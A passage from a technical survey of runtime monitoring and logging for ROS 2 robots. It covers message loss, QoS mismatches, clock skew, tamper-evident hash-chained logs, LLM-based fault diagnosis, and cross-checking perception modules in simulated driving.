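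The middleware also sends no messages over the network for a topic without subscribers. If the detector is the only subscriber to a camera on another computer and the detector crashes, the images disappear from the network even though the camera still works. A monitor could then wrongly report a camera failure. If an engineer checks with `ros2 topic hz`, the command subscribes to the topic, so the images start flowing again and the topic looks healthy.

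The version of ros2probe described in the paper could read only DDS traffic. Version 0.2.0 added support for Zenoh. The project page advises starting the tool before the robot's nodes, since it otherwise misses their announcements and has to request a new broadcast.

Encryption is a more basic obstacle, because the design depends on DDS sending topic names and contents as readable data, and packet capture can't recover encrypted messages without the keys. ROS 2 leaves its security features off by default, but the standard tool for setting them up encrypts all DDS traffic unless configured otherwise (Fazzari, 2019, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*). Encryption also works with Zenoh (ROS 2, *Setting up security*).

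On a robot that encrypts its messages, the monitor needs its own keys to subscribe, which adds load. If its key files are missing, ROS 2 starts the monitor without security by default. The secured nodes then don't communicate with it, so it runs normally but receives no messages.

### Delivery settings that silently fail to match

Even without encryption, a subscriber can end up with no messages because of its delivery settings. In ROS 2, a publisher offers a certain quality of delivery and a subscriber requests a minimum. If any request exceeds the offer, the middleware doesn't connect them:

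| Publisher offers | Monitor requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best effort | Reliable | No connection |
| Reliable | Best effort | Connection, but the monitor may miss messages |
| New messages only | Stored messages too | No connection |
| Stored messages too | New messages only | Connection, without the stored messages |
| No deadline | A message at least every 0.1 s | No connection |

The mismatch in the first row is easy to create by accident. ROS 2's preset for sensor data uses best-effort delivery, because a fresh image is usually more useful than a complete series. Subscribers request reliable delivery by default, so a monitor with default settings receives nothing from a camera that uses the sensor preset, even if the topic name and message type match.

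As the last row shows, a subscriber that requests a deadline can't connect to a publisher that hasn't promised one. A careful engineer might request a deadline so that ROS 2 notifies the subscriber when messages stop arriving. With such a publisher, the request would prevent the connection the engineer wanted to check.

ROS 2 generates an event when settings are incompatible, and a monitor can raise an alarm if it has code to handle that event. Lee and colleagues found that most DDS implementations give only limited warnings about mismatches. Their tool, QoS Guard, checks a robot's configuration files against 41 rules before the robot starts.

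A connected monitor can still miss messages if it is slow. The default queue holds ten messages and discards the oldest when it is full. If a camera produces thirty images a second and the monitor can check only ten, the queue fills in half a second. From then on the monitor misses two out of three images, while a faster subscriber to the same topic may receive them all.

### Late messages and clocks that disagree

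Some rules need accurate times as well as complete messages. For example, a rule may require the base to stop within two seconds after an obstacle appears. If the detector runs on a server, it may put the server's time on its message, while the robot records the stop with its own clock. If the server's clock is 0.3 seconds behind the robot's, the obstacle's timestamp is too early, so the monitor measures a stop after 1.8 seconds as 2.1 seconds and reports a false violation. If the server's clock is 0.3 seconds ahead, the monitor measures a late stop after 2.2 seconds as 1.9 seconds and misses the violation.

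When the clocks can differ by up to *e* seconds, the monitor can give a definite verdict only if the measured time is below 2 − *e* or above 2 + *e* seconds. Yu and colleagues' delay measurements also assume synchronised clocks.

A message can also be out of date even when the network delivers it promptly. In the ros2probe forum thread, one user describes simulated drone flights in which the planning software ran late. Every command reached the autopilot intact but no longer suited the drone's position and speed. A monitor has to compare the command's age with the drone's movement to catch this.

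Messages can also reach the monitor out of order. Messages on one topic normally arrive in the order the publisher sent them, but messages on different topics may not. Saadat and colleagues tested this with a drone's battery system, in which one node published the battery level and a second used it to publish a status such as "critical". The monitor checked that every status matched an earlier battery level, but the status often arrived before the level it was based on, so the monitor gave wrong verdicts in every run.

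ROSMonitoring 2.0 solves this by sorting messages by publication time. It keeps a buffer for each topic, and whenever every buffer holds at least one message, it sends the message with the earliest timestamp to the oracle. Saadat and colleagues saw no wrong verdicts with sorting switched on. The method relies on messages arriving in order within each topic and, if the timestamps come from different computers, on those computers' clocks agreeing.

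Sorting messages can also make the monitor very slow, because a topic with infrequent messages holds up all the others. In the battery test, the monitor also sorted requests to change a warning light, which the drone sent only when the status changed. After the first request, messages piled up until the battery fell to 40% and triggered the next request. If a node crashes and stops publishing, the monitor stops giving verdicts on any of the topics it sorts.

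A monitor that blocks messages can bring the robot to a halt. For example, it may hold back a navigation command until a message arrives on the arm's topic, while the arm's node publishes only after receiving that command. The monitor and the node then wait for each other indefinitely. Saadat and colleagues avoided such deadlocks by leaving some topics unsorted. They plan to limit how long the monitor waits, but this could put messages in the wrong order again when one is only late. In the 2024 version, sorting works only in ROS 1.

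Another approach, described in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), is to use a monitor that gives the same verdict for every possible order of independent events. However, the monitor's size can grow faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials as the rule it checks gets longer.

### What a missing message does to a verdict

While a robot is running, a monitor has seen only the beginning of its behaviour. Many monitors therefore use three verdicts. If *u* is the sequence of events so far, the verdict is:

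- **true** if the rule holds for every possible continuation of *u*;
- **false** if the rule fails for every possible continuation of *u*;
- **inconclusive** otherwise.

*Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) states that a monitor may give one of the two final verdicts only if what it has observed guarantees that the verdict will never change.

Some rules never allow a final verdict. No finite run can prove or disprove "Every navigation goal eventually ends", because an active goal may still end later and a future goal may never end, so this rule is not monitorable. If the engineer adds a deadline of 60 seconds, a single late goal makes the rule false. Similarly, "The arm never exceeds its speed limit" becomes false at the first command that is too fast, although no finite run can prove it true.

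Whether a monitor can settle a rule can also change during a run. For example, the rule "the robot starts in test mode, or every goal eventually ends" is true at once if the robot starts in test mode. If it starts normally, no later observation can settle the rule, so there is no reason to keep monitoring it. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) distinguishes whether a monitor has already settled a rule from whether it still could after the events it has seen.

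Some monitors divide the verdict "inconclusive" into finer ones. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes one version, with "presumably true" and "presumably false". The division affects the robot when the monitor enforces its rules. ROSMonitoring 2.0 blocks a service request even if the verdict is only "presumably false", so it may stop a request that later events would have justified.

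All these verdicts assume complete information about the relevant events so far. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) attributes the ordinary inconclusive verdict to uncertainty about future events. A lost message creates uncertainty about past events, which an ordinary monitor doesn't account for.

Rule P3, which keeps the gripper closed during navigation, shows what can go wrong. Suppose a subscribing monitor checks it using the messages "accepted" and "ended":

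| What happened | What the monitor received | Correct result | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted, ended, gripper opens | accepted, ended, gripper opens | No violation | No violation |
| accepted, ended, gripper opens | accepted, gripper opens | No violation | Violation |
| accepted, ended, gripper opens | accepted, gripper opens, ended | No violation | Violation |
| accepted, gripper opens, ended | gripper opens, ended | Violation | No violation |

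In the second row, the robot stopped at the shelf before it opened its gripper, but one lost message makes the run look like a violation. In the third row, the same message arrived late, after the monitor had already given a final verdict, so it didn't correct the error. The error in the last row is more dangerous, because the robot dropped its box while driving and the monitor didn't detect it.

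*Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) identifies both kinds of error and shows how to build monitors from a description of the possible losses. A simple monitor of this kind for the gripper rule keeps a list of the states that navigation could be in. After "accepted", the list contains only "active". If a gap in the sequence numbers shows that a message is missing, the monitor adds "inactive", because the missing message may have been "ended". When the gripper opens, the monitor reports a violation only if "active" is the only state on the list. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

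This avoids the false alarm, but the engineer still has to decide what the robot should do after an inconclusive verdict. If the monitor can block the gripper, it could keep the gripper closed until a new status message shows whether navigation is still active. This would briefly delay the robot at the shelf, but opening the gripper on a guess could drop the box.

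## Recording a robot's run so that a decision can be reconstructed

If a warehouse robot picks the wrong box, its operators may not find out until the customer complains. Engineers then have to work out what happened from the data the robot saved, which is usually the messages between nodes and sometimes also a trace of when each program ran.

### Message recordings and execution traces

The recorder rosbag2 subscribes to the topics an engineer chooses and writes each message, with a timestamp, to a file. Like any other subscriber, it can miss messages and cause losses.

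Since the Iron release, rosbag2 has written its files in the MCAP format by default. Foxglove, which developed MCAP, warns in *MCAP as the ROS 2 Default Bag Format* that the earlier default, a SQLite database, typically ran in a fast mode that could corrupt the data if something interrupted the recording. An accident can easily interrupt a recording, for example by cutting the power.

Under the MCAP specification, a recorder can group messages into compressed blocks and add an index. A program that needs the gripper messages from 14:03 can then go straight to the right blocks. Each block can also carry a checksum, a short number computed from the block's contents and used to detect accidental damage. Foxglove explains in *Announcing the MCAP storage plugin for ROS2* that engineers can switch off both the message index and the checksums on a weak computer.

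A message recording may show that the VLA published a chunk 350 milliseconds after the camera published an image, but not what the computer was doing in between. Engineers use ros2_tracing to find out. It logs short events inside ROS 2, such as a node starting or finishing the function that handles a message, and relies on a Linux tracer that can also log when the operating system switches between programs. An engineer can then tell whether the neural network itself was slow or had to wait for a busy processor. CARET, a tool from the self-driving software company Tier IV, uses similar traces to calculate how long data takes to pass through a chain of nodes. Traces don't contain the images or commands, so they can't replace the message recording.

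### What to keep from 370 gigabytes an hour

Yu and colleagues tested an imitation self-driving vehicle whose sensors produced about 830 Mbps, or about 374 gigabytes an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would produce about three terabytes.

Compression makes recordings smaller, but not small enough to upload in full. The software company Fixstars reduced a sample recording from Autoware, an open self-driving system, from 7.9 to 2.7 gigabytes. At the same ratio, the vehicle's compressed recordings would still take up about 128 gigabytes per hour of driving, which would take almost six hours to upload over a 50 Mbps connection. A company with a fleet of such vehicles therefore has to filter the data on board before uploading it.

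To save storage, a robot can record fewer topics, shrink the images or save only the minutes around a trigger. rosbag2 supports the last option with a snapshot mode, which keeps recent messages in a ring buffer where new messages overwrite the oldest. The ROS documentation page *Class CircularMessageCache* explains that the recorder writes nothing to disk until it receives a request, and then saves the whole buffer. If the request comes 30 seconds after the trigger, a two-minute buffer covers the 90 seconds before the trigger and the 30 seconds after it.

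Two minutes of data at 830 Mbps take up about 12.5 gigabytes, more than a third of the memory on the 32-gigabyte computer that was already too small for the models in Pohland and colleagues' tests. A power failure also erases the buffer, because it is held in memory.

Typical triggers are an emergency stop, a collision or a monitor's alarm. None of these occurs when the robot smoothly delivers the white box, so the engineers have no recording to check when someone complains. If a monitor's alarms are the only trigger, the engineers also can't measure how many failures the monitor misses, because the robot never saves those runs. One remedy is to also save a random two-minute clip every hour, which would add about 3% of the volume of a full recording.

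A trigger can also come too late. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues studied Volvo's driverless mining trucks in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026). They found that people often report a fault after the truck has stopped, and the time they note can be several minutes after the fault began. By then, a two-minute buffer would have overwritten the data from the start of the fault.

### The data behind one decision

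The VLA computes each decision as *a* = π_θ(*o*, *l*, *h*, *z*). Here *a* is the action chunk, *o* the images and joint angles after preprocessing, *l* the instruction, *h* any information the policy carries over from earlier steps, *z* the random noise used for sampling, and θ the network's weights. Repeating the calculation exactly requires all five inputs.

To record *o*, engineers need to save the processed image that the network receives as well as the camera's original, because the software crops and scales the original first, and a later version may do this differently. The processed input takes little storage. If the VLA receives two images of 224 by 224 pixels five times a second, with three bytes per pixel, the total is 1.5 megabytes a second, or 5.4 gigabytes an hour. Engineers still need some original images to check whether scaling removed an important detail, such as the label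 on the box.

A rerun can also miss the error because it draws different noise. If one noise sample in 20 makes the VLA reach for the white box, 30 reruns with fresh noise have a 21% chance of never showing the error. Saving the random seed (the number that initializes the random number generator) avoids this, provided the rerun uses the same generator and makes the same draws in the same order.

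To reconstruct what the arm did, engineers also need to know which part of the chunk the controller executed, and when. In the forklift example, the controller skipped 10 of the 20 commands, so an investigator who assumed that it executed all 20 would reconstruct the wrong movement.

A rosbag2 recording of the warehouse robot's run can include the camera images, joint angles and action chunks, but not the processed images, noise or weights, because the VLA doesn't publish them.

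Software for testing policies often saves more. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open framework that saves the configuration of each trial, every observation passed to the policy, every action chunk and the reason the trial ended. Seeds are optional. The framework can discard the rest of a chunk and run the policy again, and safety checks can modify single actions. The paper doesn't list these changes among the saved data, so the saved chunks may not match the arm's movement.

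The policies in their tests were built on commercial language models such as GPT-6 Astra. An engineer can save the name of such a model but not its weights, so they can't rerun the decision if the supplier withdraws the model.

*Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, comes closer to recording the full list. For each run, its software saves all seeds, the task and policy settings, and hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents). It can also return a receipt for the transformed input when the policy is connected through the OpenPI interface.

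### Why a replay is not a rerun

During playback, rosbag2 republishes the recorded messages, so engineers can run an old and a new detector on the same images.

Replay works less well for a policy, because the recorded world doesn't respond to new actions. Suppose the original VLA reached left and a new version reaches right. The next recorded image still shows the arm on the left. Engineers can use a replay to see what the new version would do at any single recorded moment, but they need a simulator or a real robot to find out whether it would complete the pick.

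*EmbodiedIntentBench* (2026), a benchmark for mobile robots, replays the same recording for competing programs that decide which observations to process. Its checks confirm that the recorded inputs lead to the same timings and results each time, but the checks don't repeat the simulation, the neural network's calculations or the hardware measurements.

Even with identical inputs, weights and noise, a network's output can vary slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and a different chip or software library may split them differently. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change which box the arm reaches for when two options are almost tied. Saving the original chunk is therefore safer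 than recomputing it.

Replaying saved results avoids the rounding problem. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) presents software that records every change to a robot's list of objects and their relations, such as "the box is in the gripper", with a reference to the supporting observation. In 103 simulated trajectories of a humanoid robot, replaying the changes always produced exactly the same final state. An investigator can use such a log to find out what information the planner received before it acted, but not why the detector labelled the white box as blue, because replaying the log doesn't run the detector.

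### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. This recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal data, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that researchers still had to determine which data to record, how often and over what period. Existing recorders cover very different periods, typically 17 to 25 hours for a flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for a car's recorder, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020).

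*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The box stores time-stamped records in a ring buffer, and data flows only from the robot to the box so that recording doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. The records have fields for motor commands, actual motor positions, camera frames, and each decision with its reason. However, apart from a header, the only mandatory fields in these records are the robot's clock time and a checksum, so a manufacturer could follow the draft without storing any sensor readings or decisions.

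The decision field suits a robot that follows written rules, but a VLA doesn't produce a reason that the box could store. The draft also has no dedicated field for a learned model's version, although manufacturers can add their own fields. The record's checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits the record can compute a new checksum.

### Making changes to a log detectable

A hash chain makes later edits easier to detect by linking each record to the one before it. Li's software builds one as follows:

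1. The program gives the new record a number *i* and adds the event *u*ᵢ and the previous record's hash *h*ᵢ₋₁.
2. It puts these fields in a fixed format and computes *h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁, *u*ᵢ), leaving out a format version number here for simplicity. SHA-256 is a standard function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result.
3. It stores *h*ᵢ in the record and writes the record to disk.
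4. To check the log, a reader recomputes every hash from the beginning and stops at the first mismatch.

If someone changes record 42 from "policy version 8 active" to "policy version 7 active", its hash no longer matches. If they recompute that hash, record 43 still contains the old hash, so they have to recompute every later hash too. They can do this if they control the whole log. To detect the change, somebody else must hold an earlier copy of the final hash. That copy also exposes the deletion of records at the end, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain.

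The robot could send its latest hash to the warehouse's owner every minute, so that the manufacturer couldn't rewrite earlier records unnoticed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly points out that the protection of Amazon's cloud logs depends on trusting Amazon, so it fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. A hash chain can't show that the robot failed to log an event or logged a false one.

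The idea is older than its use in robots, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey later used hashes to protect the log entries a computer had written before an attacker took it over.

In Li's tests on the 103 trajectories, the software detected all 412 damaged records, and the chain added only 1.72% to the size of the log. But adding 500 records one at a time took 52 seconds, because the program checked the entire chain before each addition. Li considers this version unsuitable for fast data streams. Large sensor files can stay outside the chain, with only a reference in the log.

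### Records of which version was running

If the warehouse robot received a new VLA on Wednesday, engineers investigating Tuesday's pick need the old VLA and the preprocessing code and settings it used. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that links each trained policy to the code revision, the policy it was derived from and a frozen copy of its training data. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds model and deployment identifiers to entries in a hash-chained log, so an auditor can list all events involving one model between two dates.

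The log should also record when each version took control, because engineers sometimes reverse an update. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a staged update procedure on a simulated robot arm. After compatibility checks and isolated tests, the new version runs in "shadow" mode while the old version keeps control. A shadow run has the same weakness as a replay, because the camera images result from the old version's actions.

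Over six rounds of updates, immediately replacing the old version gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. The staged procedure had no unsafe activations and a success rate of 67.4%. When a new version's behaviour drifted after activation, returning to the old one worked in 79.8% of cases. A robot that switches back may run version 7, then 8, then 7 again within a day.

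### Diagnosing faults with language models

Language models can read the structure of a ROS 2 system well but have been less successful at finding the cause of a fault. In *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026), they correctly answered an average of 98% of questions about nodes and topics.

In *ROS Help Desk*, Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana (2025) combined a language model with programs that check logs, camera images and laser scans. They injected seven types of fault, such as delayed images and crashed nodes, into a simulated wheeled robot. The system reported the correct fault every time, compared with 29% for an earlier assistant that had no such programs and responded only to user queries. Much of this success came from the conventional checks, which identified the fault and passed the result to the language model.

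Its diagnoses were right about the node 83% of the time and the type of error 89% of the time, but about the true cause only 18% of the time. The true cause was always the deliberate fault injection, which real robots don't have, so Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana didn't treat the 18% as a main result.

Seegers and colleagues worked with 12 real incidents involving Volvo trucks, each with a known software fix. Their system starts from a short fault report and one vehicle recording. Conventional programs pick out the relevant signals, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Several separate sessions of the model then look for causes using different methods. If the report suggests a cause, only one session receives it.

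One truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and sometimes drove onto it. The truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched off the search for ground it must not drive on. The person who reported the problem blamed the speed control because of the excess speed. A single language model with the same tools as the full system followed the reporter's theory and missed the fault, while the full system found it but ranked it third.

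The full system named a faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 8 for the single model. Its median cost was $8.69, compared with $0.94. Seegers and colleagues note that the two-case gap could be due to variation between runs. Two Volvo engineers also judged whether any of the three explanations identified the defect. One accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in only four, so the measured accuracy depends heavily on who judges it. The file-based score also has little relevance to a VLA that reaches for the wrong box, because the error may be in its weights rather than in its code.

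Some faults can't be diagnosed from logs. A missing camera image can result from a wrong setting, a loose cable or both. In *SPINE*, Ham, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore let a language model run live checks and ask a person to inspect the hardware. They planted faults in two real, remote-controlled robots with two arms each. Novices using the system fixed all the faults. Without the system, people using the coding assistant Claude Code fixed 76% on one robot and 99% on the other. When Ham and colleagues removed the instructions for physical checks, the system fixed only 57% on the first robot, although they ran each case just once.

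For learned policies, *RoboLineage* includes a language-model review of recorded runs. On 500 runs covering 25 tasks, the review was 96% accurate on whether the robot had succeeded and 88% accurate on the phase in which it failed. Human reviewers agreed with one another on these questions 97% and 91% of the time. For the warehouse robot, such a review could show that the pick went wrong while the arm was reaching for the box. To find out why the VLA chose the white box, engineers would still need the input, noise and weights used for that decision.

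## Checking perception modules against one another

An investigator can look at a recorded image and see that the detector labelled a white box as blue. A monitor has no correct label to check against during the run, but many robots perceive the same scene with several sensors, so it can often compare their detectors. If the camera's detector reports three people in front of the robot and the laser scanner's detector reports two, at least one is wrong.

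When two perception modules disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) therefore separates fault detection, which is determining whether anything is wrong, from fault identification, which is determining what is wrong and where. Identification matters because the right response depends on the fault. A self-driving car can ignore an error in the estimated position of a vehicle on the far side of a divided highway, but it has to brake for a pedestrian the camera missed.

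### From failed tests to faulty modules

Their model describes perception as a graph of modules and outputs. An arrow runs from each module to the output it produces, and from each output to any module that uses it. In a car with a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner), for example, each sensor's detector outputs a list of obstacles, and a fusion module combines the two lists into a third. The monitor uses only these outputs, so it doesn't matter whether a module is a neural network or a conventional program. However, the monitor needs the separate lists, which some robots never publish.

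Engineers first write down how each module and output can fail, for example "the camera list lacks an obstacle". Each failure mode *i* has a value *f*ᵢ, which is 1 if the failure is happening and 0 if it isn't. The monitor can't observe these values directly. It runs consistency tests, each of which covers certain failure modes, and then looks for the smallest set of failures that explains the results:

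- minimise *f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ, such that
- for every failed test, at least one failure mode that it covers has the value 1, and
- if an output is faulty, so is the module that produced it.

In this version, a passed test adds no condition, because two detectors trained on similar data can make the same mistake and agree.

### Why two faults can defeat three detectors

Suppose the car also has a radar, a pedestrian is within range of all three sensors, and the monitor compares each pair of detectors:

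| What happens | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three detect the pedestrian | pass | pass | pass | No fault |
| Only the camera misses the pedestrian | fail | fail | pass | Camera faulty |
| Camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian | pass | fail | fail | Radar faulty |
| Camera misses the pedestrian, lidar gives a wrong position | fail | fail | fail | Any two of the three |
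| All three miss the pedestrian | pass | pass | pass | No fault |

In the third row, the monitor flags the radar as faulty, although the radar is the only detector working correctly. If the car then stops using the radar, it is worse off than it would be with no monitor.

A system of *n* units that test one another is *t*-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faulty units when there are at most *t* of them. This requires *n* ≥ 2*t* + 1. The limit comes from research in the 1960s, in which the units were processors in a computer. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies it to perception.

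To see why, suppose there are only 2*t* units, split into two halves, and that all tests within each half pass while all tests between the halves fail. These results could occur whichever half is faulty, so no algorithm can tell which one is. With three detectors, *t* is 1, and identifying two faulty detectors takes at least five.

There must be enough units, and at least *t* others must test each one. A third condition requires each large enough group of units to test enough units outside it. In one of the paper's examples, five units form a ring and each tests only the next. Five units could in principle reveal two faults, but this ring can reveal only one.

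Few robots have five independent ways to detect a pedestrian. The 2022 paper offers another approach, a factor graph, which looks for the most probable set of faults instead of the smallest. It learns from training data how often each fault occurs and how reliable each test is. Suppose the camera and lidar detectors are each faulty 5% of the time, independently, and the radar 0.1% of the time. For the results in the third row, the two explanations then have these probabilities:

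- camera and lidar faulty, radar working: 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.999 ≈ 0.25%
- radar faulty, camera and lidar working: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.09%

The monitor now correctly chooses the first explanation, even though that explanation involves more faults. If the training data had put the camera's and lidar's fault rates at 1%, the same calculation would again have identified the radar as faulty. The method therefore depends on fault rates that may change with the weather or the location.

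### A simulated car and a deer

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck and an overturned truck blocking the lane. Apollo produces four lists of obstacles, from the camera, lidar, radar and fusion modules. For each of the six pairs of lists, the monitor checked three things every 0.3 seconds:

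- whether the lists contain the same number of obstacles in the area both cover;
- whether the positions of matching obstacles differ by 2.5 metres or more;
- whether matching obstacles have the same label.

The factor graph was correct in 96.7% of its judgements about whether an output fault was present, but this figure is high partly because faults were rare. The published percentages are consistent with 146 actual faults among 1,980 judgements (165 test samples with 12 possible output faults each). On those counts, a monitor that never reported a fault would have scored 92.6%. The factor graph found 98 of the 146 faults (67%), and 17 of its 115 fault reports were false.

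For the simpler task of detecting whether anything was wrong, raising an alarm whenever a test failed was correct 89.1% of the time. The factor graph was less accurate, at 76.7% averaged over outputs and modules, because it sometimes treated failed tests as false alarms.

The number of faults the system is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are. If every test caught every fault it covers, Apollo's 18 tests could identify any five simultaneous failure modes. That number drops to three if a test may pass when everything it covers has failed, and to zero if a test may pass when even one thing it covers has failed. The smallest-set monitor in the experiments relied on this last assumption, so it had no guarantee.

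In another scenario, not included in the monitor's training, a deer crossed the road. At first the radar detected the deer but the camera didn't, and the deer was still beyond the lidar's range. The monitor correctly identified the camera as faulty 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop.

As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and camera detectors both missed it, so their obstacle lists agreed and the alarm stopped. The alarm resumed only when the radar detected the deer again. A car that sped up when the alarm stopped would have driven towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test should treat an obstacle as probably still present after it leaves a sensor's view.

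Across ten repetitions of the scenario in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. But every run contained a real fault, so the runs provide little evidence of how often the monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary drives.

### Comparing objects with raw lidar points

Even when a lidar detector misses a deer, some of the laser beams may have hit the animal. A monitor can look for these points without using a second detector. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, describe such a monitor, developed at Intel Labs:

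1. The monitor divides an area of 100 by 100 metres around the car into half-metre cells.
2. It removes lidar points that belong to the ground or to things the car can drive under, and assigns the rest to cells. Each point in a cell raises the probability that the cell is occupied.
3. It marks the area covered by each object on the perception system's list, plus a small margin.
4. If a cell is probably occupied but no object covers it, the list may lack an obstacle. If an object covers no cell that is probably occupied, the object may not exist.

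An object listed in the wrong place can cause both kinds of mismatch. To test this, Buerkle and colleagues took correct object lists from a simulator and moved objects further from the car. The monitor reliably caught shifts of more than 0.7 metres, or 0.4 metres with smaller cells. With real lidar recordings, it still caught about 90% of large shifts and missed the rest mainly because something blocked the lidar's view of the objects. The check is weaker when an object appears too close, but that error usually makes the car more cautious.

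The grid contains no speeds, so a second check compares consecutive reports of the same object. It predicts the object's next position from the reported speed and direction. It raises an alarm if the new position doesn't fit the prediction or if the object would have had to accelerate or turn impossibly fast.

This check caught sudden speed errors above 2 metres per second, but steady ones only above 6. With a tenth of a second between reports, a steady error of 3 metres per second shifts the predicted position by 30 centimetres, which measurement uncertainty can hide. The monitor can therefore miss an error of this size, which Buerkle and colleagues consider dangerous because an error of about 3 metres per second can make a moving pedestrian appear to be standing still.

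Both checks together took about 30 milliseconds on a modest processor of a type that manufacturers can certify for safety functions.

### Which errors matter for the planned path

Perception errors are so frequent that a car stopping for every one would make little progress. Some are harmless, such as missing a parked car on a side street, but missing the same car in the lane ahead could cause a crash. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates how much an error adds to the risk of the planned path.

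Suppose a monitor finds that the radar detected a car that is missing from the fused list. The method then works as follows:

1. It builds an alternative scene that contains the missing car.
2. A prediction network generates 1,000 possible futures for each scene, based on the vehicle's current plan. Each future gets a cost that reflects how dangerous it is.
3. The method chooses a threshold θ such that 99% of the futures in the perceived scene cost no more than θ.
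4. It estimates the risk *R* = Pr(*B* > θ | *A* ≤ θ), where *A* is the cost in the perceived scene and *B* the cost in the alternative one. This is the probability that the alternative scene is dangerous, given that the perceived scene is not.
5. It raises an alarm if *R* is above 0.9 even on the most cautious estimate.

The method samples the two scenes separately, so its samples don't show how *A* and *B* are related. It therefore uses the lowest value of *R* that any relation would allow. Ignoring sampling error, this is 1 − Pr(*B* ≤ θ)/0.99, or zero if that is negative. If the missing car is in the lane and only 5% of the alternative futures stay within θ, *R* is at least 1 − 0.05/0.99, or about 0.95, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the car is parked on a side street and 97% of the futures stay within θ, the lowest possible *R* is 0.02 and the monitor raises no alarm.

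The threshold also prevents alarms about dangers the car has already perceived correctly. If another vehicle cuts in front of the car, both scenes contain that danger, so a small error in a distant cyclist's speed hardly changes the risk.

Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated driving scenarios with deliberate perception errors. The car collided in 24 scenarios, and the method raised an alarm in 22 of these, on average 4.72 seconds before the collision. It also raised an alarm in 5 of the other 76. Two simpler methods caught about as many collisions, but only around a quarter of their alarms were correct. One, which accounted for other road users possibly steering towards the car, raised an alarm in more than nine out of ten scenarios.

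These results depend on favourable alternative scenes, which were made by adding a little noise to the road users' true positions, as if another monitor had already detected each error and reconstructed the actual scene. On Apollo, the factor graph detected only two thirds of the output faults.

The method's statistical guarantee doesn't cover the best result either. With 1,000 futures per scene, the published formula allows an error of 3.9 percentage points in each measured frequency. This exceeds the 1% of futures above θ, so the formula, taken literally, would never trigger an alarm at this setting. It would need about 15,000 futures per scene.

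### Components that reveal nothing internal

Companies that build robots often buy learned components from suppliers who don't share the training data or the network's weights. If the robot has only one component for a task, there is also no second output to compare. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor that forecasts whether the whole system is about to break a safety rule, rather than judging whether such a component's output is correct.

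One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the line, so the safety metric is *y* = |distance| − 5, which is negative while the aircraft is within that limit.

The monitor is a second network that receives the first network's recent outputs, recent values of *y*, and context such as the time of day and cloud cover. It forecasts a range for *y* at each upcoming time step. For example, *y* is −2 when the aircraft is 3 metres from the line. If the pessimistic end of the forecast is −1.2, −0.4 and 0.3 over the next three steps, the monitor raises an alarm because the last value is above zero.

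Sharifi and colleagues generated 1,996 taxiing scenarios in a flight simulator to train and test the monitors. In many of them, the aircraft followed an imaginary line parallel to the centreline and more than 5 metres from it. The camera network's output indicates that an aircraft on that line is well centred, and the error can be detected only from the measured distance.

The method therefore needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the component, such as the satellite positioning used here. A warehouse robot that gets its distance to the nearest person from the detector itself has no such measurement.

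The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately of the four forecasting networks in the study, both for the aircraft and for a simulated car that had to stay in its lane.

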